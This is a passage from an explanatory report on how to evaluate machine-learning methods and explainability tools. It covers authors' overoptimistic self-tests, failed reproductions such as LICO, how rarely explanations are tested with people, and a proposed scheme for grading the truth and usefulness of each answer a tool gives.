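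Steady progress could also produce a long run of winners, and methods that lost may never reach journals. But if each new method had been a substantial advance, the best should be far ahead of plain SMOTE in an independent comparison. The review cites a 2019 benchmark of 85 such methods on 104 datasets. The best method beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the type of classifier, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Excluding ties, new methods won 79% of their comparisons with SMOTE in the papers that introduced them. Both results can be true, because a method can win most comparisons by margins too small to matter to most users.

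Tuning probably contributes to the lead that authors report for their own methods. In 35 of the 71 studies whose evaluations Intharah and colleagues examined, the authors chose their method's settings, or how many examples to create, by looking at results on the evaluation data. That share rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. Some authors also tried many more configurations of their own method than of its competitors. In one study, they selected their method from 294 configurations but tried only two for SMOTE. If the scores of those configurations differed only by chance, independently and with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best of each on the evaluation data would create a lead of between 4 and 5 points. Real configurations are much alike, so the actual effect would be smaller.

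In the review, new methods won 80% of the decided comparisons on original data and 75% on data that the authors had modified or generated, so using such data does not appear to have helped the new methods.

### Who tested the explainability tools

Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet so far, and they propose trying it with people in various roles and with different levels of experience. The results may depend on who fills it in, because some boxes call for interpretation. For example, the method for groups of learning agents can answer questions of the form "When do the agents do this?" The researchers counted these as "How to be that?" questions because the purpose was similar, but another assessor might have left that box empty.

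They also developed the form by applying and revising it, so it may suit the kinds of system they had in mind better than others. The six completed forms show that its designers can use it, but nobody yet knows whether two outside assessors would fill it in the same way for the same system.

JADBio is one of the products that Paterakis and colleagues scored in their 112-question coverage study, and most of the study's authors work for the company behind JADBio. Their employment is not evidence of why they gave any particular tick, and their main criticism, that no existing product covers the whole process of building a model, applies to JADBio too.

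Assessors who work on a product know where to find each of its features, but even if they try to be fair, they may overlook a feature in a competitor's manual. When the list of questions is short, one oversight can change the ranking. On analysis set-up, for example, AutoGluon is one tick behind JADBio and SageMaker Autopilot, so a single missed feature could account for the gap.

Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, tested their tool on people. The tool lets users ask about a model in ordinary language and answers with SHAP scores, counterfactuals or a new prediction. Three energy specialists each answered five questions about a building's electricity use with a conventional dashboard, then five similar questions with the assistant. They got 14 of 15 answers right (93%) with the dashboard and all 15 (100%) with the assistant, a difference of one answer.

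All three specialists gave the assistant top marks for ease of use and willingness to use it again. But they all used the dashboard first, so they had already practised on nearly identical questions before they tried the assistant. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the assistant's results. The ratings are a good reason to run a larger study in which half the participants start with the assistant, but they can't show which tool is better.

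The paper's main technical claim has a different weakness. According to the abstract, the assistant interprets 94% of users' requests correctly, compared with 76.8% for an earlier system. But 94% is the highest of eight results, from four language models each tested on two sets of 100 requests. The lowest was 74%, and two of the four models averaged about the same as the earlier system. The 94% also comes from the researchers' own test sets, while 76.8% is the published figure for the earlier system. The paper does report all eight results.

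### The LICO reproduction

LICO trains image classifiers on labelled pictures while also making them organise what they learn to match how a language model represents the labels. Its inventors reported in 2023 that this gave more accurate classifiers and better saliency maps. In *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (2024), Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues tried to reproduce these results at the University of Amsterdam and mostly could not.

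| Pictures | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with LICO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 20% of the data | 49.8% | 48.2% |
| Imagenette | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, only 2,500 pictures | 28.5% | 18.6% |

The first four differences are small. The ImageNet figures come from a single run, and the next three differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they don't show an improvement, but they don't clearly show harm either. The last row is more surprising, because the inventors had said LICO was particularly useful when data were scarce.

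Fletcher and colleagues tested the quality of the maps by removing pixels in the order of importance given by the map, and by starting with a blurred picture and sharpening pixels in the same order. On the combined score, LICO did worse in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and map method. Its maps also overlapped less with the outlines of the objects in the pictures (0.141 against 0.185). The overlap result is harder to interpret, because a network may really be using the background, and a faithful map would then show it.

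The published code for LICO was incomplete, so this reproduction was not a clean test of the method. The code lacked the training loop and one of the two training objectives that LICO adds. The code for the other objective did not match the paper, and the reproducers thought the mismatch made it meaningless. They tried the inventors' version of this objective and then their own, written from the paper's description, but neither gave the reported results. They emailed the inventors for more than four weeks. The inventors uploaded the partial code after one request but never replied.

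Fletcher and colleagues accept that their version of LICO may differ from the original in important ways, and conclude only that outsiders cannot reproduce the results from the paper and the public code. This is serious for anyone considering using LICO, since they would have the same paper and code, but it does not show that the method doesn't work.

One failed reproduction also can't show how much authors in explainability overrate their tools in general. The repeated fraud-analyst experiment can't show this either, because its design differed from the original's in several ways. Estimating it would require testing many methods, with each method tested by its authors and by outsiders under the same conditions.

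### What authors know and outsiders may not

Authors know how to use their own tools, which gives them one real advantage as testers. When Nießl and colleagues swapped the test designs, they had to choose settings for methods they had not invented, and they accept that the inventors might have chosen better ones. They fixed the settings before seeing any results, which kept them from favouring a method but also from correcting a poor choice.

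Outsiders can also test a tool on work it wasn't designed for, or in a way that hides its strengths. NEMO can handle patients with missing data, but the PINSPlus study included no such patients. SFMEB avoids normalisation, a step that can go wrong on difficult data, but the settings included from the other gene study had no such data.

In explainability, for example, sparse autoencoders scored poorly at steering in AxBench. Their scores improved when Jørgensen and Hansen set them up more carefully, but on concepts that suited the autoencoders.

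The most relevant test of a tool depends on who will use it. A method that works only when its inventors set it up is of little use to a lender that has to set it up alone. For that lender, a fair test by competent outsiders is more informative than the inventors' best result.

Somebody also has to test a new tool first, and it is nearly always the people who made it. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) treat these first tests as exploratory research, meaning a search for ideas that might work, in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*. Confirmatory research tests a precise claim, with the test fixed in advance, to weed out false positives. Both are necessary, but problems arise when authors present exploratory results as confirmatory. On this view, the three energy specialists' answers are a respectable exploratory result.

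Outsiders also have hopes for the results, such as a clear winner or a striking failure to report. Boulesteix and Eugster therefore call a comparison neutral only if its main purpose is the comparison itself, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the methods, data and criteria rationally. Someone who published a rival method six months ago would hardly qualify as neutral. Many neutral comparisons still use only 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few when performance varies so much between datasets.

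### Remedies

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before collecting or looking at the data. The lender could register that it will send the new letter to a random half of the next 1,000 refused applicants and count how many in each half get a loan within three months. It could not quietly switch to counting satisfied customers. But it could still have planned an easy test, for example by giving the other half a letter that nobody could understand. Of the 69 studies in the SMOTE review that proposed a method, only one had a registered plan, and it was also the only one that found no advantage for its method. That fits the idea that registration reduces overoptimistic results, but it is a single study, and it also compared its method with a simple alternative that the others had left out.

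Nießl and colleagues suggest that authors guard against an easy test by also running their finished method on a design that another team published for a different purpose. This takes little work if that team has shared its code. The borrowed design may not show everything the new method can do. Authors could also still adjust the method after seeing the result, so this check works best together with registration.

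In blinded scoring, judges don't know which tool produced each output. This directly addresses authors' tendency to see what they expect in a saliency map, and it takes little effort when the outputs look alike. It doesn't work when the format reveals the tool, as when one tool draws a bar chart and the other writes a paragraph. Blinding also doesn't prevent bias in the choice of cases, so somebody should draw those at random before scoring begins.

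Outside raters are the obvious remedy for the scoresheet and the coverage table. At least two people with no connection to any of the products should score each one separately, and the authors should report how often they agreed. The raw percentage can mislead, because raters who give few ticks will agree on most questions by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

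Suppose two raters agree on 90% of the 112 questions. If each ticks 30% of them, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, and kappa is 0.76, which is good. If each ticks only 5%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero, so 90% agreement is no better than chance.

High agreement doesn't make the ratings correct. If a sales brochure lists a feature that doesn't work, two raters who rely on it will both tick that feature. Raters can also share a bias, which is a concern now that language models do some of this work, because sessions of the same model may make the same mistakes. In the SMOTE review, AI sessions extracted the data, and separate sessions repeated a sample without seeing the first answers. The two sets agreed on 84.2% of 1,706 values. Because the sessions could share errors, the review also included hand checks of samples and used a different model to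 check which papers the search should include.

Sharing code, data and questionnaires lets other people check whether a result is optimistic, though it doesn't make the result less so. The swap experiment was possible only because four teams had published working code. Most of the papers that Nießl and colleagues considered came without it. Sharing can also help authors. SFMEB's code miscalculated some of the scores, and correcting the error made the method's lead larger than its authors had claimed. Krjutškov and colleagues have published their questionnaire, code and test requests, so anyone with access to a few energy specialists could repeat their study in the opposite order.

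Independent replication can address more of these problems than any other single remedy, because new people choose the cases, tune the tool and judge the outputs. It is also the slowest and most expensive remedy, and outsiders may misuse the tool. The replicating team can reduce that risk by asking the tool's authors to check the set-up before anyone sees results, and then not letting them change it. The Amsterdam team asked for clarification but never received it.

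A replication should also do more than rerun the original code, since all four methods in the swap experiment passed that check. For the lender's letter, a consumer organisation could run the trial at another branch, with new applicants and its own count of who got a loan. The lender's staff would confirm beforehand that the letters were correct, and would see the results at the same time as everyone else.

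## Grading the evidence behind each answer

Few explanations get an independent trial like the one proposed for the lender's letter. Many are never tested with people. Published estimates of the share that have been tested this way range from under 1% to about a third.

### How often researchers test explanations

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. Sixteen of those were off topic. Three people read each of the other 237 and found some kind of test with people in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, the researchers had expected 30% or 40%.

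Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the 0.7% is correct only if none of them tested anything on people, which can't be true. The second search did not include the phrase "user study", and Pičulin and colleagues' analysis included 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

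All 237 papers that they read mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract, yet 109 (46%) reported no test of the explanations with people. Some of the 109 described their method as explainable by design, and others compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier. Eleven of the papers found by the narrower search cited a 2017 article criticizing untested explanations, but five of them had not tested their own.

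Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The model recorded only what the papers claimed, so the 56% includes papers with poor tests of faithfulness as well as papers with good ones.

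Suh and colleagues cite two smaller reviews. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from leading AI conferences, and Wells and Bednarz reviewed papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

| Count | Papers | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, everything found | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues, papers that mention human testing or feedback | 237 | 54% |
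| Moshkovitz and colleagues, three machine-learning conferences | 617 | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, a computer vision conference | 79 | 19% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, a language-processing conference | 108 | 20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 | 20% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | 32% |

The figures differ mainly because their denominators differ. The 18,254 papers include scientific work that uses an explanation to study something else and may not need a user study, while the conference papers are mostly about explainability itself. The search methods also differed. Moshkovitz's team checked every paper for a user study, but Suh's team checked only those whose title or abstract suggested one. Between 10% and 20% of explainability papers at leading AI conferences probably test their explanations on people. The share in the wider literature is probably lower, but 0.7% is too low.

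Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some researchers simply asked participants whether the output was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors.

People who use explainability methods in their own projects are not much more thorough. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, about 71% of them academics. Of these respondents, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility, but only 35.3% had used a quantitative metric and 11.8% had run a user study. Another 23.5% had not checked whether the explanations were correct, and most of them assumed so because the explanations looked as expected. Of all respondents, 76% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, which may be true, but many had little evidence for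 it.

### Published schemes for judging evidence

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five points for explainability papers:

1. The paper defines precisely what the explanation is for and who will use it.
2. An experiment could refute its claims.
3. It tests faithfulness in a way that suits the stated aim. A convincing picture does not count.
4. It names a concrete use in the real world. "Helps trust" is too vague.
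5. It tests the explanation with people in the intended setting.

The checklist rightly separates faithfulness from usefulness, but it gives one verdict on a whole paper, and a tool that answers a dozen questions needs a separate verdict for each answer. A paper can also pass the second point by making a claim that could be refuted, even if nobody has tried to refute it.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want to judge individual claims. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and turn the lessons into guidelines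 for auditors. Each claim would link to the assumptions and experiments it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. Software might estimate how likely a claim is to be true, but people would make the final judgement.

Their worked example is an invented study of a model that labels possible heart attacks as urgent based on short descriptions of patients. The researchers claim to have found the parts of the model responsible for the label. Auditors check the data, rerun the experiments with new random seeds and get similar results. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the model's internal score for "urgent" with its score for "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite effect.

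For example, suppose the model chooses between "urgent", "non-urgent" and "unclear" with internal scores of 1, 1 and 2. It turns a score z into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all the options, so "urgent" gets 21%. If an experiment lowers the score for "unclear" to 0, the probability of "urgent" doubles to 42%. The model still does not distinguish urgent cases from non-urgent ones, since both scores are still 1. Repeating the experiment would give the same misleading result, so a replication deserves credit only if the measure fits the claim.

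Medicine has a more developed system, GRADE, which Lan and colleagues cite as a precedent. Panels that write treatment guidelines use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence for relieving pain and low-certainty evidence for prolonging life. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five reasons:

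- risk of bias, for instance because doctors knew which patients got the drug
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question
- imprecision, usually because the studies were small
- publication bias, when unfavourable results probably stayed unpublished

A panel can also raise the rating, for example when an effect is very large. People grading explanations can likewise rate each outcome separately and use GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating. The starting levels suit explanations less well, because a randomised trial can show that an explanation helps people but not that it is true of the model. GRADE is also designed for comparing a body of studies, and most explanations have one study or none.

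The fourth scheme is a reporting form. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose an "explainability card" for medical devices. The card describes the explainability method, its intended users and task, its limitations and how the developers validated it. It also reports results on consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness. The card sets no pass marks because Lago and colleagues think these should depend on the application.

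They illustrate the card's criteria with two kinds of heatmap on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Ablation CAM did better than the other kind on both plausibility and fidelity. But even in this example, they did not test usefulness, which requires medical professionals.

Their advice to test plausibility before fidelity, and to bring in doctors only for explanations that pass both, could hide a classifier's flaws from the doctors. They describe a classifier that identifies sick patients from information in the background of the image. A heatmap that correctly showed this would be faithful but implausible, so the plausibility test would screen it out before the doctors saw it.

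### Claims that go further than the evidence

A researcher can also test one claim and publish a stronger one. Two audits in 2026 looked for this in mechanistic interpretability. The larger, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), covers 186 claims from 50 papers. It places both the method behind each claim and the claim's wording on a ladder with three rungs.

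| Rung | Typical method | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Train a simple classifier to read a concept from the network's activity | "The concept can be decoded from this layer" |
| Intervention | Remove or replace part of the activity | "Changing this part affects the output" |
| Counterfactual | Show that the part is necessary, or that no other could do the job | "This is the circuit for the task" |

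Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher rung than their method. The gap was two rungs for 12.4% of the 185, as when researchers read a concept from a network's activity and wrote that the network "encodes" it. Overstatement was as common in the body of papers as in their abstracts, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain it.

The share of claims counted as overstated depends heavily on how one reads ordinary words. The audit's coding rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. The rules also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". A language model did the main coding with human oversight, and when seven models repeated it from fixed instructions, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues warn against using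 the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that readers can't judge the strength of a finding in this field from the verb used to describe it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports the smaller audit. Every experiment on a network's internal parts depends on assumptions. For example, researchers who replace the signals in one part and see the output change usually assume that the replacement did not activate a normally dormant route through the network. If it did, the result is weak evidence of how the network works without the replacement.

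None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of those assumptions. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, but three partly examined how the results would change if one failed. Eight relied fully or partly on a good score, such as one for faithfulness, instead of arguing that the score supported the causal claim. The other two were critiques of such scores.

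Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no section on assumptions. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which are unlikely to reveal a section in the main text. Requiring a separate section is also a strict standard. The more useful part of their proposal is that authors should name each assumption, say what evidence they have for it, and explain how the conclusion would change without it.

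### A grading procedure

None of these schemes gives each answer its own grades for truth and use. The procedure here combines parts of them with the tests from earlier sections. The combination is new, and nobody has yet tried it on a real tool.

**The first step is to check that the output answers the question.** An output that doesn't answer it gets no grade, however well tested it is. The lender's attribution of zero for the loan amount would fail this check if the applicant had asked whether to request a smaller loan.

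**Step 2: The assessor writes the answer as a claim that its test can support.** Past scores are enough to check "Applicants with more missed payments score lower", but checking "You would have been approved with one missed payment" requires rerunning the lender's formula for that applicant. The assessor should also name the main assumption, such as that the lender will still use the same formula when the applicant reapplies.

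**Step 3: give one grade for truth and another for use.**

| Grade | Truth about the model | Use to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Somebody says that the answer is correct | Somebody says that it helps |
| Illustrated | It looks right on chosen examples | A few chosen users say that it helped them |
| Tested | It passed a reported test that it could have failed | People did better with it than a comparison group on a task that needs the answer |
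| Independently replicated | People with no stake in the result confirmed it on new cases | People with no stake confirmed the benefit with new participants |

When grading use, the assessor also records whether the participants were real users doing their real task or other people doing a simplified one. Ratings by a language model involve no users, so they do not raise the grade above "asserted".

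If an answer fails a sound test, the assessor marks it "contradicted" instead of grading it. Otherwise, an answer that failed two careful tests could rank above one that nobody has examined.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example of why a replication needs new cases as well as new people. Suppose all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron becomes active whenever the model picks a masculine word in Spanish. It may respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from a person's job, or it may respond to men, which would be harmless. Repeating the experiment on similar sentences would not settle the question, however many teams did it. Researchers would need to test sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

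**Step 4: lower a grade by one level for each serious problem.** The reasons come from GRADE, with the examples adapted to explanations.

| Reason | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Bias | The tool's makers picked the cases or judged the outputs knowing which tool produced them, or the comparison was unfair |
| Inconsistency | Reasonable tests of the same claim disagree |
| Indirectness | The test used another version of the model, another kind of case or a different question |
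| Small sample | The result is compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and none |
| Selective reporting | The authors ran several comparisons and reported the best |

A real test never falls below "illustrated", because even a poor one shows what happened in some cases. The difference between a user study and the real task has its own entry in step 3, so it should not lower the grade a second time. The energy specialists' trial of the assistant would start at "tested" for use and drop one level to "illustrated" because of its tiny sample and fixed order.

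**Step 5: Two people grade each answer separately and write down the reason for every grade.** Careful graders will sometimes disagree about whether a problem is serious. The written reasons let a reader see where their reasoning differed and decide who was right.

The grade an answer needs depends on what would happen if it were wrong, so the procedure sets no minimum. A developer looking for bugs can follow up an answer graded "illustrated", because a false lead may waste only an hour. A letter that tells people how to get a loan should contain only advice graded "tested" or higher for truth.

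Any scheme like this can also give false confidence. Lan and colleagues warn that checklists carry this risk, and want auditors to treat them as one consideration among several. The main danger here is that "tested" can mean anything from a quick check that changing the network's weights changes the saliency map, to a rerun of the model on hundreds of cases. Readers therefore need the description of the test as well as the grade.

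### Why one combined score would mislead

Suppose the four grades were worth 0 to 3 points, with 0 for a contradicted answer, and the lender averaged the points for truth and use. It is considering two letters.

The first letter gives the false reason, employment history, and suggests applying again after another year in the job. Many applicants do this and get a loan, because by then the lender no longer counts their old missed payments. Two independent trials confirm that the letter helps. It gets 3 points for use and 0 for truth, an average of 1.5.

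The second letter contains the scoring formula. Outside experts have confirmed that the formula is correct, but nobody has checked whether applicants can use it. The letter gets 3 points for truth and 0 for use, which also averages 1.5.

The lender should treat these letters differently. The second letter might need only a clearer layout and a trial. The first letter won't help anyone whose income is the problem, and a regulator who reads it will think that the lender penalises people for changing jobs. Its success in the trials makes it more dangerous, because the lender has a reason to send it to everybody.

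Taking the lower of the two scores doesn't solve the problem, because both letters would get 0 and nobody could tell from that whether to correct a letter or rewrite it.

### One tool and twelve questions

Suppose the lender is considering an explainability tool whose vendor says it answers nine of the twelve questions applicants ask most often. An assessor checks all twelve and gets the results below. The grades include any lowering, and a dash means there is nothing to grade.

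| Question | What the tool offers | Right kind of answer? | Truth | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would get me approved? | A counterfactual | Yes | Tested | Tested, real task |
| How does my score compare with a typical approved applicant's? | Attributions with a stated reference applicant | Yes | Tested | Asserted |
| What would I score if I asked for 15 thousand? | A calculator that reruns the formula | Yes | Tested | Asserted |
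| How far could my income fall before you would refuse me? | A range of incomes | Yes | Illustrated | Asserted |
| How do you score people in general? | A short decision tree that imitates the formula | Yes | Illustrated | Asserted |
| Has anyone like me been refused? | Similar past cases | Yes | Asserted | Asserted |
| Whose loans did you learn from? | A description of the data | Yes | Asserted | Asserted |
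| Would asking for less help me? | The attribution for the loan amount | No | – | – |
| How often do you refuse people who would have repaid? | Accuracy on past loans | No | – | – |
| Where did you get my income figure? | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Who can overturn this decision? | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Has the formula changed since last year? | Nothing | – | – | – |

The accuracy figure fails because it covers only people who received loans. The lender cannot see whether those it refused would have repaid.

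For example, the assessor lowers the grade for the income ranges from "tested" to "illustrated" because the sample was small. The vendor tested the ranges on 12 approved applicants and found no errors, but a tool that was wrong about one applicant in five would still make no errors in 12 cases about 7% of the time.

| Standard | Questions | Share of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor claims an answer | 9 | 75% |
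| The output is the right kind of answer | 7 | 58% |
| A test supports its truth | 3 | 25% |
| A test with real users also supports its use | 1 | 8% |
| Outsiders have replicated either result | 0 | 0% |

A coverage table would show only the 75%. The tool may still be useful despite the low figures further down, because four of the seven suitable answers may be correct even though nobody has tested them properly. The lender can use those figures to see what to ask the vendor for before buying and which answers it could already safely put in a letter.

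### A complete record

The record below is for the tool's best-supported answer. It uses the layout of the card by Lago and colleagues and adds entries for the question, the grades and the reasons for them. All the results are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | What would get me approved? The applicant will use the answer to decide whether to apply again, and for how much |
| Answer | "If you apply for 10 thousand and nothing else changes, we will approve the loan" |
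| Does it answer the question? | Yes. No lender could make this sentence true and still refuse that application |
| Method | A counterfactual search that changes only the loan amount. It explains one decision at a time |
| Context of use | Refused applicants who read a letter at home, under the scoring formula now in force |
| Main assumption | The formula and the applicant's other figures stay the same until the new application |
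| Test of truth | Staff drew 500 refused applications at random, changed each one as advised and reran the formula. It approved 488 (97.6%). The other 12 failed because the tool had rounded the amount up |
| Consistency | Changing an applicant's income from 60 to 60.6 thousand raised the advised loan by 0.3 thousand, as the formula implies |
| Plausibility | Not graded, since an answer can sound right and be false |
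| **Grade for truth** | **Tested** |
| Test of use | The lender sent the full letter to a random 500 of 1,000 refused applicants and a letter with only their score to the rest. Within three months, 90 in the first group (18%) and 60 in the second (12%) had a loan |
| **Grade for use** | **Tested, with real users doing the real task** |
| Bias | The lender's own staff ran both tests. They drew the cases at random and took the results from loan records, so the grades stand |
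| Inconsistency | Nobody can judge this from one trial |
| Indirectness | None. Both tests used the current formula and the lender's own applicants |
| Small sample | The gain of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.4, which excludes zero |
| Selective reporting | The lender registered the trial and reported everything it had planned to measure |
| Limitations | The trial did not record whether the smaller loan was enough for what the applicant needed. Some people can't use advice to borrow less |
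| Recommendations | Round the advised amount down. Grade the answer again whenever the formula changes |
| What would raise the grades | For truth, outsiders rerun the formula on a fresh sample of applications. For use, a consumer organisation repeats the trial at another branch |

A second assessor is most likely to disagree with the entry on bias. Random selection and official records leave the staff little room to favour the letter, but the staff did choose what to compare it with. They chose a letter that stated only the score, which was a fair comparison. If the other group had received only a refusal, the benefit might have come from the score alone, and the grade for use should have dropped to "illustrated".
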